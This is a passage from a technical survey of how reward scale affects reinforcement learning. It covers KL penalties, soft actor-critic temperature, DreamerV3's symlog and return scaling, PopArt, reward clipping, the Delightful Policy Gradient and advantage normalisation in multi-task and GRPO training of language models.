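Adam prevents the worst of this instability by limiting each parameter's step to roughly $\alpha$, whatever the size of the error, but this means that larger returns need more steps to fit. With a learning rate of 0.00025, a single output offset needs about 4,000 steps to reach 1 and about 4 million to reach 1,000. A real network needs fewer steps because many weights change together, but large returns still take longer to fit.

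Very small rewards cause a different problem. A critic's initial predictions are random, and their size does not depend on $c$. If these predictions differ by 0.1 between states while the true values differ by 0.001, the policy at first learns mostly from noise.

If the critic had learned its task perfectly, multiplying the rewards by $c$ would only multiply every advantage by $c$, so these problems concern the speed and stability of learning. The effect is more serious when the policy (the actor) and the critic share layers, because the update to those layers is the sum of the actor's part and the critic's part. With normalised advantages, the actor's part does not depend on $c$. The critic's part is its error times the sensitivity of its output to the shared layers. The error grows with $c$, and the sensitivity can also grow with $c$ once the output weights have become large enough to produce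 the bigger values. If the two parts are equally large at $c = 1$, then at $c = 10$ the critic's part makes up 91 per cent of their combined size if only the error has grown, and 99 per cent if the sensitivity has too.

Adam rescales the combined gradient but doesn't change the critic's share of it, and neither does a lower learning rate. Only a smaller weight on the critic's loss would restore the balance. Without that change, the shared layers come to represent whatever predicts returns, at the expense of what helps to choose actions. This could change how the policy behaves on new inputs, but that is conjecture, because the experiments described below measured task performance and not which features the networks used.

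### Reward balanced against a KL penalty

The factor matters most when the objective contains a second term that does not grow with the reward. In language-model training, this is often a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities of the two policies, times a coefficient $\beta$. For one prompt with possible answers $y$, the objective is

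$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

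The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. $\pi^*$ depends on the rewards only through $r/\beta$, so multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\beta$ by 10.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90 per cent of the time and answer B 10 per cent. B earns a reward of 1 and A earns nothing. The best policy multiplies the original odds of B, 1 to 9, by $e^{c/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$:

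| Factor $c$ | Equivalent $\beta$ with the original rewards | Best probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 23.2% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 69.1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99.96% |

The learning rate affects how quickly the policy approaches these probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. The reward scale determines how much weight the reward has relative to the reference model. If the reward for B is accurate, the large factor is an improvement. If a reward model has overrated B, the large factor makes the policy give the wrong answer almost every time, while the small factor limits the damage.

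Normalisation does not always remove this effect. Some programs subtract the KL penalty from the reward and then normalise the total, which divides both by the same number and preserves the ratio $c/\beta$. GRPO normalises the reward alone, which cancels $c$, and then adds the penalty separately. The trade-off does not arise in the many implementations without a KL penalty.

### The entropy bonus in soft actor-critic

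Soft actor-critic, a method for robot control and similar tasks, adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The bonus is the policy's entropy times a temperature $\eta$. For a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, the entropy equals $\log|\mathcal{A}|$ minus the KL divergence from the uniform policy, so the previous derivation applies with the uniform policy as reference. In a one-step task, the best policy is proportional to $e^{r/\eta}$.

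In longer tasks, the value of the next state joins the reward in the exponent. *The Point to Which Soft Actor-Critic Converges* (2023) gives the optimal value as

$$V^*(s) = \eta\log\sum_a \exp\frac{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]}{\eta}.$$

Multiplying both the reward $r$ and the temperature $\eta$ by $c$ multiplies $V^*$ by $c$ but leaves every exponent in the policy unchanged, so only the ratio of reward to temperature affects the policy. A policy of this form is close to uniform at very high temperatures and nearly deterministic at very low ones. According to *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (2026), a theoretical paper on systems with many agents, the entropy term shifts the average-reward objective by an amount of order $\eta\log|\mathcal{A}|$. Dividing all rewards by ten without changing $\eta$ makes this shift ten times as large relative to the rewards.

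The original *Soft Actor-Critic* paper (2018) tested several reward scales on Ant-v1, a simulated four-legged robot. With small rewards, the policy became nearly uniform and performed much worse. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution. The paper reports that the reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning.

The two failures have different causes. When the entropy bonus outweighs the rewards, a nearly random policy is the best one under the combined objective, so longer training would not help. With large rewards, the best policy should earn close to the maximum reward, but the agent stopped exploring before it found it.

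Later versions adjust the temperature automatically. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the rule, which minimises

$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\eta\,(\log\pi(a\mid s)+\bar{\mathcal H})\big],$$

where $\bar{\mathcal H}$ is a target entropy. The derivative with respect to $\eta$ is the current entropy minus the target, so the temperature rises when the policy becomes too predictable. If someone multiplies all rewards by ten, the temperature eventually rises tenfold too, and the original balance returns. The designer now chooses how random the policy should be, instead of how much randomness is worth in units of reward.

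### Early experiments with rescaled rewards

By 2017, researchers often multiplied rewards by 0.1 when they used DDPG, a control algorithm whose critic estimates the value of each action and whose policy outputs a single action. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested this practice in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* by multiplying rewards by various constants on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with five random seeds per setting. They ran each test with and without layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a standard size.

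Very small factors badly hurt performance on both robots, and learning failed on HalfCheetah with factors below 0.01. Factors of 1 and 10 often worked well. Otherwise, the results were inconsistent across robots and scales, and layer normalisation changed them. DDPG has no entropy bonus, so soft actor-critic's trade-off between reward and entropy cannot explain the failures. The effect of layer normalisation suggests that the cause lies in the networks and their optimisation, as Henderson and colleagues argued. Their critic also had a fixed penalty on large weights, which may matter more when rewards are small, but the experiment does not separate these possible causes.

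*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) includes a test of reward scaling without a neural network. The agent moved along a chain of nine states and stored its policy and values in a table. The researchers multiplied all rewards by a constant, trained the agent for 5,000 steps with 20 seeds, and measured performance in the original units. Performance fell rapidly as the constant moved far from 1 in either direction. They noted that in such a small problem, choosing a new learning rate for each scale would also have solved this.

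They doubted that this remedy would be enough for larger problems. On 57 Atari games, an agent that learned from the original rewards did very poorly, even though it used RMSProp, an optimiser that also divides by the recent size of the gradient, and capped the total gradient. PopArt, a method that rescales the critic's targets during training, performed much better. Rewards in these games differ by more than a constant factor because they also vary within each game, so the Atari result is weaker evidence about $c$ alone than the chain experiment.

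### Symlog and return scaling in DreamerV3

DreamerV3, an algorithm from Google DeepMind, learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on episodes simulated by that model. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) wanted to use one set of hyperparameters for more than 150 tasks with very different rewards. They treated the difficulty of training the critic on large numbers and the balance between reward and entropy as separate problems.

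To compress large numbers, DreamerV3 uses the function

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1),$$

whose inverse is called symexp. It maps 10 to 2.4 and 10,000 to 9.2, and it barely changes values near zero. For large returns, multiplying by $c$ therefore just adds about $\ln c$ to the target.

A critic trained to fit compressed returns by squared error can undervalue risky actions with a high average return, and so change the final policy. For example, if a situation leads to a return of 0 or 1,000 with equal probability, its value is 500. The best prediction on the symlog scale is the average of 0 and 6.91, which converts back to about 31.

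DreamerV3 avoids this distortion when it predicts rewards and returns. Its critic assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values, or bins, which are exponentially spaced and extend to about 485 million in either direction. The training target puts all its weight on the two bins closest to the observed return, a method called "twohot". The prediction is the probability-weighted average of the bins, so a critic that has learned the two outcomes above predicts 500. The loss compares only probabilities, so its gradient for each output score is the predicted probability minus the target probability, which lies between −1 and 1 however large the return is. The critic's output weights also start at zero, because random initial predictions could delay learning.

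To balance reward and entropy, DreamerV3 divides each advantage by $\max(1, S)$, where $S$ is a running average of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns. Using percentiles keeps a few extreme episodes from setting the scale. DreamerV3 uses the same entropy weight, 0.0003, for all tasks.

The floor of 1 means that the balance between reward and entropy is protected from rescaling only while the range of returns stays above 1. Multiplying all rewards by ten has no effect on the balance if the returns span a range of 50, but it makes reward count ten times as much against entropy if they span 0.05. Hafner and colleagues included the floor because dividing by a tiny spread would amplify noise in the predictions when an agent has found hardly any reward, and could stop it from exploring. They rejected ordinary advantage normalisation because it gives reward a fixed weight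 against entropy, even when no reward is within reach. They also rejected a fixed target entropy because agents using it explored slowly when rewards were sparse.

In tests on 14 tasks, removing any one of DreamerV3's robustness techniques lowered average performance. The world model objective mattered most, followed by return scaling and the twohot predictions, but each technique affected only some tasks. DreamerV3 also improved on earlier methods in BSuite, a collection of 468 small test configurations, especially in the part that tests robustness to reward scale.

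### DreamerV3's techniques in PPO

*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these techniques would help an algorithm without a world model. The researchers added them to a standard PPO implementation and ran it on 57 Atari games with three seeds each and 35 robot-control tasks with five seeds each. The highest possible Atari scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in VideoPinball. The usual way to handle this range is reward clipping, which limits the size of each reward, so they ran the Atari tests with and without it.

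| Setting | PPO with all techniques, compared with plain PPO | Effect of adding symlog alone |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, clipped rewards | Similar | Worse |
| Atari, original rewards | Much better, but slightly below plain PPO with clipping | Much better |
| Robot control, returns from 0 to 1,000 | Worse | Worse |

When the team removed techniques one at a time from the full set, only removing symlog hurt performance on Atari. This fits the earlier analysis. PPO already normalises advantages, so multiplying rewards by a constant affects it mainly through the critic, where symlog acts. The evidence is indirect, because the original Atari rewards also vary in size within each game.

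The experiment is a poor test of return scaling for the same reason. Sullivan and colleagues found that return scaling worked best together with PPO's own advantage normalisation. Return scaling divides a whole batch by one number, so normalising the advantages afterwards cancels it.

Twohot predictions helped DreamerV3 but generally hurt PPO. Without symlog, Sullivan and colleagues had to choose a single range of values for each set of tasks. For unclipped Atari games, they spread 255 bins evenly from −15,000 to 15,000, so neighbouring bins were 118 apart, far too coarse for a game with a top score of 10. Coarse bins do not fully explain the result, because twohot predictions also did worse than plain PPO when combined with symlog. The researchers suggested that the techniques might suit world models in particular, or that PPO was simply a stronger starting point.

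### Scale-robust training since 2025

Later systems have kept some of these solutions and replaced others. *DyMoDreamer* (2025), an extension of DreamerV3, still scales returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which keeps the twohot critic but drops return scaling. Dreamer 4 learned from recorded play alone to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

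Dreamer 4's policy update uses only the sign of each advantage. It makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, averaging the two groups separately. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.3 keeps the policy close to a frozen earlier copy. Multiplying every advantage by a positive number leaves the signs unchanged, so it doesn't affect the update or its balance with the penalty. However, the method ignores the size of the advantages, so an action with an advantage of 0.01 counts as much as one with an advantage of 10.

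The system also limits how much losses interfere with each other in shared layers. While its main network learns several tasks at once, it divides each loss by a running estimate of that loss's typical size. During reinforcement learning, the main network stays frozen and only the small policy and value heads on top of it change, so large critic errors cannot reshape the shared features. Training the whole network at this stage brought small additional gains but required more computation.

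Normalising rewards is not always harmless, however. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) studied agents that learn to maximise empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can influence what happens next. Normalising rewards made little difference in tasks with continuous movement. In the survival game Craftax-Classic, normalising them throughout training significantly lowered the empowerment values that the agent learned, and varying the amount of normalisation during training worked better. These values are learned estimates, so the drop does not by itself show that the agents acted worse.

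The overall scale also matters in newer kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning for image generators that turn noise into a picture in several steps. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) combined six rewards, seven ways of weighting the steps and five scales for the whole loss, with three runs of each combination. The scale changed the highest reward a run reached, although for four of the six rewards the same weighting was best at every scale. Because the comparison uses the peak within each run, it cannot distinguish a scale that slows training from one that leads to a worse final model.

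## Larger rewards in some situations than in others

Raising the rewards in only one situation gives that situation a larger share of the learning signal, and no single learning rate can restore the original balance. Multiplying every reward by the same number keeps each situation's share the same.

To see the size of the effect in the two-cue task, suppose for now that the agent has a separate logit $z$ for each situation, with $p=\sigma(z)$ the probability of the correct action. A situation that pays $R$ for the correct action has an expected reward of $Rp$, so the gradient on its logit is

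$$\frac{d}{dz}\,Rp = R\,p(1-p).$$

We can call this the situation's pull. An untrained agent has $p=0.5$ in both situations, so the pull is 2.5 in A, where the reward is 10, and 0.25 in B, where it is 1. A's pull weakens as the agent masters A, but while $p$ is still 0.5 in B, A's pull falls below B's only once $10\,p(1-p)$ drops below 0.25, when the agent is right in A about 97 per cent of the time.

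The agent also improves in B in the meantime. With small steps of plain gradient ascent, a logit that starts at zero takes a time of $(2z+2\sinh z)/R$ to reach $z$, so the agent follows the same learning curve in B as in A, at a tenth of the speed. The two pulls become equal when the agent is right 98.5 per cent of the time in A and 82 per cent of the time in B. With separate logits, the smaller reward only slows learning, and Adam removes most of this delay because it rescales each logit's gradient separately.

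### Shared parameters and limited steps

The imbalance does more harm when faster learning in one situation means slower learning in the other. One cause is a limit on the length of each step, which many training programs impose to keep learning stable. Suppose the combined movement of the two logits is capped at a small fixed distance per step. With equal rewards, each logit at first moves 71 per cent of that distance (the squares of the two shares add up to 1). With rewards of 10 for A and 1 for B, A's logit at first moves 99.5 per cent of the distance and B's moves 10 per cent. The agent then needs about two and a half times as many steps to reach 75 per cent in B as it would with equal rewards.

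Shared parameters are the other cause. The policy in the two-cue task has one weight per cue rather than separate weights for each situation, so both situations update the same two weights. When they push a weight in opposite directions, as they do for cue 1, the larger gradient determines which way it moves. Adam cannot correct for this because it receives only the sum of the two gradients. If the network is too small to handle both situations well, larger rewards also determine which one it handles poorly. Even in a large network, they can affect which cue the agent learns to rely on.

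A value network can make the imbalance worse. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that doubling the returns quadruples the updates to the network's lower layers, which compute features, because the errors and the top-layer weights both double. A tenfold difference in reward can therefore become a hundredfold difference in those updates.

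### Success rate as a second weight

Even when rewards are equal, some situations can contribute more to the learning signal than others. The policy gradient for a situation is the cross-entropy gradient from training on labels, multiplied by the policy's current success rate $p$ in that situation, whereas cross-entropy weights all situations equally. Osband (2026) argues in *Delightful Policy Gradient* that weighting by success rate is a mistake, because it directs learning to situations that the policy already handles well. Progress in those situations raises $p$, which increases their weight further.

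Osband gives the example of a classifier that devotes more of its gradient to an image it gets right 99 per cent of the time than to one it gets right half the time. The weight $p$ is larger for the first image, but the gradient on the correct answer's logit is smaller. That gradient is $p(1-p)$, because the weight multiplies a cross-entropy gradient that shrinks as $p$ rises, and it is greatest at $p=0.5$. The table gives the gradient on this logit when a correct answer is worth 1. Its last column applies Osband's method, explained below, without a baseline.

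| Success rate | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient | Osband's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.082 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.047 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0050 |

Policy-gradient updates are small both for images the model has already solved and for hard ones. When the model gives the correct label a probability of 99 per cent or 1 per cent, the update is only about a twenty-fifth as large as at 50 per cent. With cross-entropy, the update is about twice as large at 1 per cent as at 50 per cent, so hard images have much more influence on training.

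### The Delightful Policy Gradient

Osband's remedy multiplies each term of the policy gradient by a gate. For an action $a$ with advantage $U$, the surprisal $\ell=-\log\pi(a)$ measures how unlikely the action was under the current policy. "Delight" is the product of the two, and the gate is

$$w=\sigma\!\left(\frac{U\,\ell}{\eta}\right),$$

where the temperature $\eta$ is 1 in all of Osband's experiments. An action with a probability of 1 per cent has a surprisal of 4.6. If its advantage is 0.5, the gate is 0.91 and the update goes through nearly whole. If its advantage is −0.5, the gate is 0.09. For an action with a probability of 90 per cent, the gate stays close to 0.5 in both cases. The method thus keeps rare successes and discards most of what it could learn from rare failures, on the ground that the policy already avoids those actions.

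Osband proves two propositions about simplified tasks. The first concerns a single situation with at least three actions, one of them correct, and a policy that is equally likely to choose each wrong action. Trying a wrong action moves probability to the other wrong actions as well as to the correct one. The gate leaves the average direction of the update unchanged but multiplies the variance of the movement among wrong actions by $w_-^2$, where $w_-$ is the gate's value for wrong actions. With 100 actions, a success rate of 50 per cent and a baseline of 0.5, the gated update has 4 per cent of the ordinary update's misalignment with the true gradient. This benefit disappears as the batch grows, because the movements among wrong actions then average out even without the gate.

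Proposition 2 covers several situations with separate parameters and no baseline. The policy gradient weights situation $n$ by its success rate $p_n$, and the gate changes this weight to $p_n\,\sigma(-\log p_n/\eta)$, which equals $p_n/(1+p_n)$ at $\eta=1$. For $\eta>\tfrac12$, the new weight still rises with $p_n$, but the gate falls as $p_n$ rises, so the weights move closer together. The average update then points closer to the cross-entropy gradient, however large the batch. For example, with two situations of two actions each, success rates of 90 and 10 per cent, and $\eta=1$, the gate reduces the ratio of the weights from 9 to 5.2 and raises the cosine between the average update and the cross-entropy gradient from 0.78 to 0.92.

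The proposition guarantees an improvement but not a large one. Without a baseline, the gate for a correct answer lies between 0.5 and 1, so it changes the relative weight of two situations by at most a factor of two. Hard situations still get far less weight than under cross-entropy, as the table shows. A baseline makes the correction much stronger. With ten actions, evenly spread errors and a baseline equal to the success rate, the formula from the first proposition gives a multiplier of 0.98 at 1 per cent success and 0.006 at 99 per cent. This overshoots equal weighting, giving an image that the policy gets right half the time about 30 times the weight of one it gets right 99 per cent of the time. Proposition 2 does not cover this case.

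Cross-entropy is also not obviously the right target. Osband shows that, for steps of fixed length, weighting by $p_n$ gives the largest immediate gain in average success, while equal weights give the largest immediate gain in the average logarithm of success. The argument for equal weights is that they lead to greater gains over many steps. In a simulation with 100 situations and exact gradients, the gated method did learn faster than the ordinary policy gradient.

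### Tests of the method

The clearest experiment uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A small network guesses each digit and is told only whether the guess was right. The gated method closed about half the gap between the policy gradient and training on the labels. To separate the effect of sampling noise from that of the average update's direction, Osband then drew up to 100 guesses per image, which removes most of the noise. Even the exact policy gradient, computed from the true labels, led to more errors after 10,000 steps than the gated method did, with each of four baselines. The exact gradient has no noise from sampling guesses, so the direction of the average update must matter.

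In token reversal, a small transformer must output a sequence backwards. With sequences of ten symbols from a vocabulary of two, the method's regret, a measure of accumulated error, was below 0.01, compared with about 0.03 for the best-tuned version of PPO and about 0.08 for PMPO, which weights actions by advantage alone. The gap grew with longer sequences and larger vocabularies, where correct outputs are rarer. On 28 simulated control tasks with three runs each, the method matched or beat the best of its main rivals on most tasks and was never the worst. Both experiments fit the theory, but neither separates the effect of reweighting situations from the effect of reducing noise.

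In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) prove that the method converges to the best policy when every situation has its own parameters. They also give a counterexample with shared parameters, where situations with conflicting advantages keep the method stuck at a suboptimal policy. On MNIST, a network with shared parameters still recovered from bad starting points faster with the gate than without it.

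The gate does not correct for unequal rewards. In a follow-up, *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026), Osband notes that doubling every reward doubles every delight and pushes the gate towards a hard threshold, so advantages should be of order one. In the two-cue task without a baseline, the untrained agent's gate for a correct action is 0.999 in A and 0.67 in B, which raises the ratio of the pulls from 10 to 15. Subtracting each situation's value brings the ratio back to 10, but no lower.

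### Reward clipping

The simplest remedy is to cut off large rewards. DQN, the deep Q-network with which DeepMind learned to play Atari games, estimates the value of each action and uses the same settings for every game. Because scores differ so much between games, it clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1:

$$r' = \max(-1, \min(1, r)).$$

Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 changes nothing in Pong, where every reward is already in that range. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600, but after clipping each counts as 1. The agent then learns to collect as many rewards as it can, whatever their size, so clipping can change which policy is best. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes clipping's success to the design of many Atari games, in which collecting frequent rewards is a good way to get a high score.

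Clipping also only partly equalises games, because some give rewards much more often than others. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the length of DQN's gradients on 57 games. Across 95 per cent of the games, the typical length varied by more than six orders of magnitude with the original rewards and by almost four with clipping, which is still too wide a range for a single step size to suit every game.

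### PopArt

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed PopArt, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". It leaves the rewards alone and rescales the numbers that the value network has to fit. The network produces a normalised value $n(s)=w\cdot h(s)+b$, where $h(s)$ is the output of its last hidden layer, and the program converts it back to the original units:

$$v(s)=\sigma\,n(s)+\mu.$$

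Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are a running mean and standard deviation of the returns. (This $\sigma$ is a number, unlike the sigmoid function above.) For each new return $G$, the algorithm goes through three steps:

1. It updates the statistics with a small rate $\beta$, so that $\mu'=(1-\beta)\mu+\beta G$ and $\nu'=(1-\beta)\nu+\beta G^2$, and sets $\sigma'=\sqrt{\nu'-\mu'^2}$.
2. It adjusts the last layer to cancel the effect of the new statistics on every prediction, with $w'=\dfrac{\sigma}{\sigma'}w$ and $b'=\dfrac{\sigma b+\mu-\mu'}{\sigma'}$.
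3. It trains the network on the normalised error $\dfrac{G-\mu'}{\sigma'}-n(s)$.

Suppose $\mu=0$, $\sigma=1$, $w\cdot h=1.5$ and $b=0.5$, so the prediction is 2. If the statistics change to $\mu'=10$ and $\sigma'=5$, the second step changes $w\cdot h$ to 0.3 and $b$ to −1.9. The normalised value is now −1.6, and the prediction is still $5\times(-1.6)+10=2$. Without this step, every change in the statistics would alter the predictions for all situations, including predictions that were already right.

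PopArt updates its statistics before it updates the network, so a sudden large return cannot cause an enormous update. The normalised target always lies within $\pm\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$, which is about ±100 for $\beta=0.0001$. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested PopArt on a network that converts binary numbers below 1,024 into their values and receives the number 65,535 once every 1,000 examples. Normalisation without the second step learned faster than no normalisation, but its errors on ordinary numbers jumped after each outlier, which did not happen with PopArt.

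Later tests gave different results on how wide a range of reward scales PopArt can handle. Hessel and colleagues found that PopArt improved performance across several orders of magnitude of reward scale in the nine-state chain from the previous section. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested an actor-critic agent on Catch, a small game, with 12 seeds per setting, and found that PopArt helped only when rewards were too large. With rewards multiplied by 1,000, the agent scored 0.996 with PopArt and 0.002 without it. With rewards divided by 1,000, it stayed near the level of random play with or without PopArt.

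### Atari without clipping

With PopArt in place of clipping, the typical gradient length differed by less than a factor of 100 across 95 per cent of the Atari games. Van Hasselt and colleagues could therefore train Double DQN, DQN's successor, on the original rewards. Overall performance barely changed. The agent with PopArt did at least as well as the one with clipped rewards on 32 of 57 games, and the median difference in human-normalised score was 0.4 percentage points, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player's score is 100.

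Behaviour in individual games changed a great deal. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent did not favour ghosts over pellets, while the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts, which raised its score. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. Clipping hid the size of that reward, and the clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the PopArt agent's lower score partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which limits both agents to rewards within the next dozen or so seconds.

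PopArt uses one $\sigma$ for the whole game, so it keeps the proportions between the game's rewards. A ghost worth 1,600 points still counts 64 times as much as a pellet worth 25, whereas clipping makes the two count the same.

### One agent for many games

A single pair of statistics is no longer enough when one network learns many games at once, because the games with the largest returns would still dominate. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, give each game $i$ its own value output and its own $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$. They also use these statistics in the policy update, which becomes

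$$\Delta\theta \propto \left(\frac{G-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}-n_i(s)\right)\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

This is the ordinary advantage divided by $\sigma_i$. The policy itself does not receive the identity of the game and has to infer it from the screen.

The shares would otherwise be unequal, since the running mean exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never rose above 15 in Bowling. The researchers added PopArt to IMPALA, which trains one network on experience from many games in parallel. The table gives human-normalised scores in per cent, as a median for Atari and as a mean for DeepMind Lab, a set of tasks in 3D worlds.

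| Tasks | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, clipped rewards | 59.7 | 110.7 |
| 57 Atari games, original rewards | 0.3 | 107.0 |
| 30 DeepMind Lab tasks (test) | 58.4 | 72.8 |

With the original rewards, plain IMPALA learned nothing on at least half the games. A control version with separate value outputs but no normalisation did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the extra outputs do not explain the gain from normalisation. Normalisation also greatly improved results with clipped rewards, which confirms that clipping leaves the games unequal. The size of the returns still depends on how often a game gives rewards and how well the agent already plays.

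### What equal scale discards

Dividing by $\sigma_i$ changes the objective from the sum of the expected returns $J_i$ to the sum of $J_i/\sigma_i$. This is harmless for Atari, because points in Crazy Climber and points in Bowling have no common meaning. But if the designer chose a larger reward in one situation because success there matters more, the division discards that intended weighting.

Suppose an agent in the two-cue task sees only cue 1, which is right in A and wrong in B. Following the cue earns 5 per episode on average, and doing the opposite earns 0.5. The rewards of an agent that chooses by coin toss have a standard deviation of 5 in A and 0.5 in B. Dividing each situation's rewards by its standard deviation makes both rewards 2. Each policy then earns 1 on average, so training doesn't favour following the cue, even though that is worth ten times as much to the designer.

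An agent that can succeed in both situations does not have to favour one over the other. Rescaling the rewards in each situation separately leaves its best policy unchanged, provided that its actions do not affect which situation it meets. Rescaling can cause problems when the agent has limited capacity or training, or when it can choose between situations. The problem is worst for rare, high-stakes situations, because a large reward may be all that makes up for their rarity. A designer who wants both stable training and unequal priorities can normalise the rewards in each situation first, then multiply them by an explicit weight for that situation.

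### Equal scale in language-model training

Training one language model on several tasks raises the same problem. *AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model on five tasks, including database queries and online shopping, which differ in difficulty and length. For each task, it subtracts the mean from the advantages of all tokens in the batch and divides by their standard deviation. The resulting model matched the best of five models that each specialised in one task, but AgentRL also changes how the model explores, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of normalisation. *VideoGen-Agent* (2026) first normalises within each prompt, which does not by itself balance whole tasks, and then applies AgentRL's method.

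Several methods start from the reward metrics themselves:

- *MedGRPO* (2025) trains a model on medical videos, where the median score on one kind of localisation task is about 0.5 in one dataset and 0.12 in another. A separate logistic curve for each dataset and task maps the median score to a reward of 0.5.
- Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *GoLongRL*, train on nine types of long-document task, each with its own metric. They divide advantages by a typical spread for the task and give more weight to correct answers on hard prompts. Together, the two changes raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 62.2 to 63.0.

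The gain in *GoLongRL* is small compared with the effect of its training data, which had already raised the average score from 53.0 to 62.2. Putting the tasks' advantages on an equal scale also does not give the tasks equal influence. Ranking and summarisation each supply only 120 of the 22,965 training examples, so they still contribute very little of the training signal.

The strongest measured effect comes from teams of models. *Dr. MAS* (2026) trains several language models with different roles to search for information together. Normalising rewards with one mean and one standard deviation for the whole team gave an average accuracy of 28.0 per cent. Using separate means for each model raised it to 39.1 per cent, separate standard deviations to 42.9, and both together to 43.8. Separate means alone gave much of the gain, so both the shared mean and the shared standard deviation had lowered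 accuracy.

Scale can also distort the choice of training data. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) describes a scheduler that picks the prompts likely to teach the model most, and warns that it may favour some prompts only because their signals come in larger units. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a different objection to AgentRL's normalisation. Tasks with equally large advantages may still be at different stages of learning, with one policy still exploring and another already settled.

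Tasks with equal advantages can still have gradients of different sizes, because the advantage multiplies $\nabla\log\pi$, whose size also varies between tasks. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO, which already makes advantages independent of the reward's units, and sampled all tasks equally often. In a mixture of three mathematics tasks, the squared gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times as large as for the others, equivalent to a learning rate up to 5.7 times as high, even though the model had almost stopped improving at that task halfway through training. Neither the size of the advantages nor the success rate nor the length of the answers explained the differences between tasks.

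Wu and colleagues also tested whether tasks with larger gradients are the most worth practising, by sampling them more often. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 69.7 to 66.0 per cent on the mathematics tasks and from 62.0 to 60.5 per cent on a mixture of programming, puzzles, mathematics and finance. A smaller model gained about one point on the mathematics tasks, but the size of a task's gradient did not reliably predict how much the model could still learn from it.

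## Dividing rewards by their spread in language model training

PopArt and AgentRL divide by a spread measured over a whole game or task. GRPO, the group-relative method for language models, divides separately for each prompt, using the standard deviation of the rewards given to a handful of answers. This standard deviation depends on the size of the rewards and on how often the model currently succeeds. Dividing by it removes information about how much is at stake in a prompt and reweights each prompt according to the model's success rate.

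### What the division removes

Suppose a grader scores three answers to one prompt 0, 0.5 and 1, and three answers to another prompt 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both groups have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.41 and 0.041. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* to argue that near-ties can change the model as much as large differences in quality.

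*SAPD* (2026), a method for training agents on recorded experience, puts the point in general form. Write the rewards in a group as $r_i = b + \alpha v_i$, where $b$ is a shared level, $v$ is a pattern of differences with standard deviation $s$, and $\alpha$ is the size of those differences. Then

$$\hat A_i = \frac{\alpha\,(v_i-\bar v)}{\alpha s+\eta},$$

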